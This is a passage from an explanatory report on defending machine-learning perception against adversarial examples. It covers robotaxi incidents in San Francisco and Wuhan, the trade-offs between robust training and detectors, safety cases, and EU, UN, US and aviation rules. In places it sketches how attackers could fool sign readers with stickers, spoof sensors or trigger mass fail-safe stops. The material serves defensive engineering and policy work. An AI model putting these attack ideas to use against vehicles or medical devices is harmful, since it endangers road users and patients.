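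SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. At a public hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car. That ratio limits how often cars can ask for help. With one operator for 40 cars and 30 seconds per request, each car could make only three requests an hour before a queue formed.

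On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis reportedly stopped in traffic in Wuhan, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. Police reported no injuries. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes this to a lost connection to the company's servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped the cars where they were. Several other vehicles hit them from behind, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that Baidu had still not published the cause by September.

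If the explanation is right, the response was fail-safe for a single car on a quiet street, but not for a hundred cars on main roads. A detector that triggers the same response would let an attacker cause it on purpose. The remedy is a fallback that each car can complete without a remote operator or a data connection, such as pulling over.

### Accuracy, speed and updates

Robustness training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, while a detector affects them only through false alarms. Raff and colleagues give a simple rule for how much accuracy a company can afford to lose. Let A be the ordinary network's accuracy and p the share of inputs that attackers have altered. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary network, that the robust network is equally accurate with or without an attack, and that all errors cost the same. The robust network then makes fewer errors overall only if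 its accuracy is above

A − p × A

If a network is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the limit is 94.05%. The assumption about the robust network is generous, since even the best robust networks lose a good deal of accuracy under attack.

In a safety-critical system, errors rarely do equal harm. If attackers alter only one input in 10,000, but each successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit is again about 94.1%. Rare attacks can therefore justify the same loss of accuracy as common ones if they are harmful enough. A company seldom knows p. To estimate it, Raff and colleagues recommend having experts check a random sample of predictions. If they find no attacks in a sample of 3,000, p is probably below 0.1%, provided the experts can recognise attacks.

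Robustness training adds computation mostly before deployment. Raff and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training against a ten-step attack accounts for only a roughly tenfold increase, so the rest would have to come from larger networks, more data or longer attacks. Once trained, a robust network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. Detectors vary more in how much computation they add after deployment. Some only compare a few numbers with a threshold, while feature squeezing runs the network at least twice. The defence from Chen and colleagues takes ten gradient steps for each CIFAR-10 picture, which is roughly 20 times the work of classifying it.

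Detectors are better suited to responding to new attacks, at least in the short term. Evtimov and colleagues found that replacing a deployed model was slow because other software depended on its outputs. Some systems had to run the old model alongside the new one until the new one had processed enough data, so known weaknesses could persist for a long time. Adding separate defences around the unchanged model allowed faster fixes. But the checks on inputs were less robust than the models they protected, and the team warned that attackers could probably fool the checks too.

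Attackers may still be faster. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that attackers often have a computing advantage over defenders because they can generate adversarial examples with little computation. This is a problem for any company that plans to keep up by retraining its classifier or detector after each attack. Stickers and other physical attacks at least take longer to replace.

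A detector can also help investigators. When a robust network resists an attack, it gives the right answer and nobody learns of the attack. A detector can save the suspicious picture with its time and location, which may be the only evidence left once the attacker has removed a sticker. Logging tolerates many more false alarms than braking does, so a car could save every frame flagged at a 1% false-positive rate, or about 1,080 pictures an hour, and use a much stricter threshold for action. The log won't contain attacks that evaded the detector, so an empty log doesn't prove that a crash was an accident.

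### Using both defences

Adversarial training and detection can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If a robust network resists 75% of attacks and a detector catches 80% of the rest, only 5% get through. That assumes the attacker doesn't know about the detector, so researchers have to test the combination with adaptive attacks.

Chen and colleagues did this for their defence, which rejects a picture if a small further change would alter the label an adversarially trained network gives it. In their most interesting test, on handwritten digits, they trained for changes of up to 0.3 and tested with changes of up to 0.4. A system succeeded on a digit if it labelled the unaltered digit correctly and no attack on that digit got a wrong label past it. An adversarially trained network that rejected low-confidence digits failed on every digit, while the system with their rejection rule succeeded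 on 90.4%.

This advantage was much smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-10, where they trained at 8/255 and tested at 16/255, their rule raised the success rate only from 10.5% to 17.1%. But tiny changes rarely triggered false alarms. When they also counted any rejection caused by a change of up to a tenth of the budget as a failure, the success rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points on digits and by less than 0.1 on photographs.

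The EU-funded research project GuardAI is combining more kinds of defence for vehicles and drones. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes methods that clean up camera and LiDAR data before the main network uses it. Another method compares the boxes that one network draws around objects with the labels that another gives every pixel, since a box marked "car" over pixels marked "road" suggests an error. An infrared camera can take over if the colour camera becomes unreliable. In January 2026, the project had early results for the separate parts but had not yet integrated those parts into complete systems.

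### Limits outside the network

Redundancy helps only if the duplicate parts fail for different reasons, and the main appeal of combining sensors is that they can do so. The software that combines their outputs needs testing too. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities in the deployed systems they examined often came from the rules for combining several models' outputs, and making each model more accurate didn't fix those vulnerabilities.

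Rate limits help against attackers who need many attempts. Evtimov and colleagues recommend that a system stop answering after several bad inputs, because their own attackers seldom succeeded the first time, even with full knowledge of the software. Raff and colleagues suggest making access harder, for instance by requiring a credit card to register. Neither measure stops someone who tests stickers on their own car. Anyone who can submit bad inputs in another person's name can also use a lockout to shut that person out.

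A company can also restrict where and when its system operates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. FintecDaily reports that when Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, it operated only in suburban areas with simpler roads.

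Such restrictions make the fallback safer. A car that brakes hard needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 55 metres from 100 km/h, and a stationary car is much less dangerous on a quiet street than on a freeway. The restrictions don't make an adversarial example harder to build, and an attacker can put a sticker on a suburban sign as easily as on a city one.

The table matches common conditions to the defence that suits them best.

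| Condition | Defence that fits best | Main reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't stop safely, as on a motorway or in flight | Robustness training with an independent backup controller | An alarm is useless unless something can take over at once |
| The task can wait and reviewers are available | Detector with human review | Reviewers can handle a 1% false-positive rate if attackers can't flood them |
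| The attacker would benefit from a stop or a backlog | Robustness training and a fallback that needs no outside help | Every alarm gives the attacker something to trigger |
| Likely attacks are small changes of a known kind | Robustness training, or a certified defence if its accuracy is acceptable | Protection is uncertain outside the chosen budget |
| The attacker can put false data into a sensor | A second kind of sensor, or a change to the first | A better classifier can't recover information that the data don't contain |
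| A known attack is already in place, such as a printed sticker | Detector for that attack now, retraining later | The attacker can design a new sticker |
| The attacker needs many queries to an online service | Rate limits, query monitoring and controlled access | No help against transfer attacks that need no queries |
| The attacker can study the product at home | Robustness training, tested with adaptive attacks | The attacker can try each new pattern against any detector in the product |
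| Attacks are rare and errors cheap | The most accurate ordinary network, with random checks | Robustness training may cause more errors than it prevents |
| Errors can kill, and a safe fallback exists | Both defences, tested together, with restricted operating conditions | The attacker may find inputs that defeat both |

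## What do laws and safety standards require?

A manufacturer may have to convince a regulator that its defences are good enough. The EU's AI Act explicitly requires measures against adversarial examples, but this requirement will not apply before December 2027 and does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Most other rules cover adversarial examples only implicitly, and none of those described here sets a minimum robust accuracy.

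### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life.

The article uses "robustness" for resistance to accidents. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The article covers attacks under cybersecurity, where it requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

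Robustness training would count as prevention, a detector as detection and a fallback as part of the response. But the article requires these measures only "where appropriate", so a company could leave one out. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a test attack or a pass mark, and only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may also cause disputes, because a clinic that alters its own patients' scans, as Finlayson and colleagues feared, is arguably an authorised user. But the article's list of attacks covers inputs designed to cause a mistake, whoever submits them.

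### Which systems, and from when?

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026 and those for products a year later. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both dates because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready.

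| System | Does Article 15 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that identifies people at a distance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Face check that only confirms a claimed identity | No | – |
| Safety component in the supply of power, gas or water | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Intrusion detector used only for cybersecurity | No | – |
| Medical device that needs an outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
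| Factory robot with an AI safety component | Indirectly, through machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Car, train or aircraft | Indirectly, through each sector's own rules | No common date |

The Digital Omnibus also clarifies that a network isn't a safety component if it only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. That exception matters for networks like Gmail's file sorter, which have no protective purpose themselves but determine what the protective software examines. A network that sorts scans before a diagnostic network reads them could be a safety component under this exception.

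Older designs are largely exempt from Article 15. If a company sells even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards. A hospital could buy a device in 2030 whose network has a weakness known since 2027. The exemption ends when the company makes a significant change to the design. If regulators treat retraining as such a change, companies will have a reason not to retrain a vulnerable network. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

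Some products can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products containing software but not medical devices or cars. The Act's introductory text tells manufacturers of high-risk AI to consider adversarial attacks when they assess risks. Its main requirements concern ordinary software security, such as access control and updates, so an assessor could easily give the neural network too little attention. The Act's standards are also at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026.

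### The European standards

Companies will look to technical standards to learn what "appropriate level" means. If a system conforms to a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

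CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, is the standard that deals with adversarial examples, and it is still a draft. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. Other clauses cover the choice of test attacks, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and the criteria for passing.

The draft defines an adversarial example narrowly, as an input with a small perturbation, but it also covers "model evasion", which it defines broadly enough to include large stickers and printed umbrellas. It states that no one can eliminate these risks, and it lets a company replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure if the company justifies the substitution in its documentation. Certified networks lose so much accuracy that many companies could probably justify doing without certificates.

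Comments on the draft may not be addressed until its second edition, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to save time by skipping the final vote on AI standards that get a positive result in the public enquiry and leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. The enquiry on this draft opened in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027, according to CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* page. The European Commission then reviews each standard before listing it (*General FAQ*). A separate standard on robustness is further behind. Work on it began in August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

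### Road vehicles

Cars are subject to the EU's vehicle approval rules instead of Article 15. The Digital Omnibus says such sector rules will include matching requirements "in due course".

Until then, the main text is UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks, reduce them and watch for attacks after sale. Its list of threats includes manipulating what a sensor measures, such as by placing a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It doesn't mention adversarial examples, so they are at most implied. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a public road sign doesn't touch any of the car's components. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, relies on No. 155 for protection against attacks.

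The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is more explicit. In its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance, it advises manufacturers to consider the risks of altered road signs, LiDAR spoofing and attempts to trigger false positives in machine learning.

In December 2024, the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. This scope implicitly includes adversarial examples, because a misread sign is an inadequate output whether snow or a sticker caused it, but it doesn't mention attackers. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. If a company gives the two standards to different teams, each team may assume that the other is testing for adversarial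 examples.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It lists "model evasion", meaning inputs crafted to cause a wrong classification, among the threats that manufacturers should address when they apply to sell a medical device. FDA guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of connected medical devices to submit a plan for monitoring and fixing security weaknesses.

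The FDA also lets a manufacturer get a plan for certain future changes approved in advance. Under such a plan, a company could retrain its network after an attack without a new application, which avoids the problem with the EU's exemption for unchanged designs.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will apply directly to medical devices that need an outside assessment. But the European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where companies can skip parts of the Act because product laws, including the one on medical devices, already give equal protection. It may limit Article 15 in this way.

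### Aviation

EU aviation law stays separate too, but the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules on AI safety components in aviation.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposal for such rules in November 2025. It covers machine learning that assists or works alongside people, and aims to show how the industry can meet the AI Act's requirements. The proposal builds on a 2024 concept paper that asks applicants to identify the security threats machine learning introduces, reduce them and check that the measures work. Adversarial inputs are among these threats, so this wording implicitly covers them but sets no specific test.

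### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's guidelines, which it calls voluntary, give companies and regulators a shared vocabulary. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. According to the OECD, NIST's main classes of attack on AI that makes predictions are evasion (which includes adversarial examples), poisoning of training data, and attacks on privacy.

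The guidelines describe defences against each class of attack and the limits of those defences. For evasion, the main defences are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, all of which reduce accuracy, require more computing power, or both. The lead author, Vassilev, states in a set of slides that it is impossible to maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time. Better training can still raise both, so the trade-off doesn't justify an undertrained network.

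In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, modelled on Kurt Gödel's logic, in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Continuous updating fits poorly with approvals that assume a fixed design. A November 2026 draft of the next edition focuses on attacks on AI agents, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

### Failure rates and attackers

Safety engineers usually estimate how often a part will fail in expected use and compare that rate with a target. This works for worn brakes and faulty chips, whose past failures are a reasonable guide to future ones, but attacks don't occur at a stable rate.

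Suppose a manufacturer's target is one dangerous misreading per 100 million hours of driving, and its 100,000 cars each drive an hour a day. Meeting the target would mean about one such misreading every 1,000 days. Then someone posts a design online for a sticker that causes these misreadings, and people put up 20 copies. If 500 of the cars pass each copy every day and the sticker works 1% of the time, the fleet makes 100 dangerous misreadings a day. That is 100,000 times the target rate, and years of earlier driving data would not have predicted it.

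Security standards grade how hard an attack is, so they don't need an estimate of how often it will happen. ISO/SAE 21434 lets a company base the grade on the time, expertise, equipment, access and product knowledge an attacker would need. These grades can quickly go out of date, because AI agents reduce the expertise needed and publishing a network's weights, as Google did with Magika, gives attackers much of the knowledge. A grade also doesn't show how many people will try the attack, so engineers can't simply add it to a failure rate.

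### What a safety case could claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can check. For a car's sign reader, the part about adversarial examples might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer has identified the likely attacks | Threat model and attacks on the complete car | Someone may invent a new attack |
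| The network resists small changes and patches | Accuracy under adaptive attacks by an independent team | A stronger attack may succeed |
| For some images, no allowed change alters the answer | Certificates | The answer may be wrong, or the attack outside the budget |
| The car notices most attacks that fool the network | Detection rate at the false-positive rate used on the road | Attackers can test patterns on their own car |
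| The car stays safe after an alarm | Fallback tests, including many cars at once | The fallback may share a cause of failure with the network |
| The manufacturer will learn of new attacks | Detector records and crash investigations | Attacks that evade the detector leave no alarm |

An attacker can choose what to attack, so a robust accuracy of 75% doesn't mean that three in four attacks will fail, though reviewers could easily read it that way. If the figure held for the 200 stop signs in a town, about 50 of them would be vulnerable, and an attacker with a copy of the network could find out which. Reviewers could misread certificates in the same way. Saxena and Verma's defence gave no guarantee for 40% of traffic signs, and an attacker would look for those. A safety case should therefore also report results for the locations or patients where an error would do the most harm.

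Detector records are weak evidence that attacks are rare, but they can be a warning that the safety case no longer holds. A manufacturer could decide in advance which events would make it restrict or withdraw the system, such as an adversarial patch that fooled several cars or a published attack on the foundation model the system uses.

Claims about consequences are easier to defend because they don't depend on how often anyone attacks. A reviewer can first assume that the attacker fully controls the network's output, then ask what the rest of the system would still prevent. If the sign reader can only lower the speed limit stored in the car's map, a fake "120" sign has no effect, even if it fools the network. A fake "30" sign on a motorway could still make the car slow down dangerously, so the safety case would need evidence from robustness tests or a detector for that attack.
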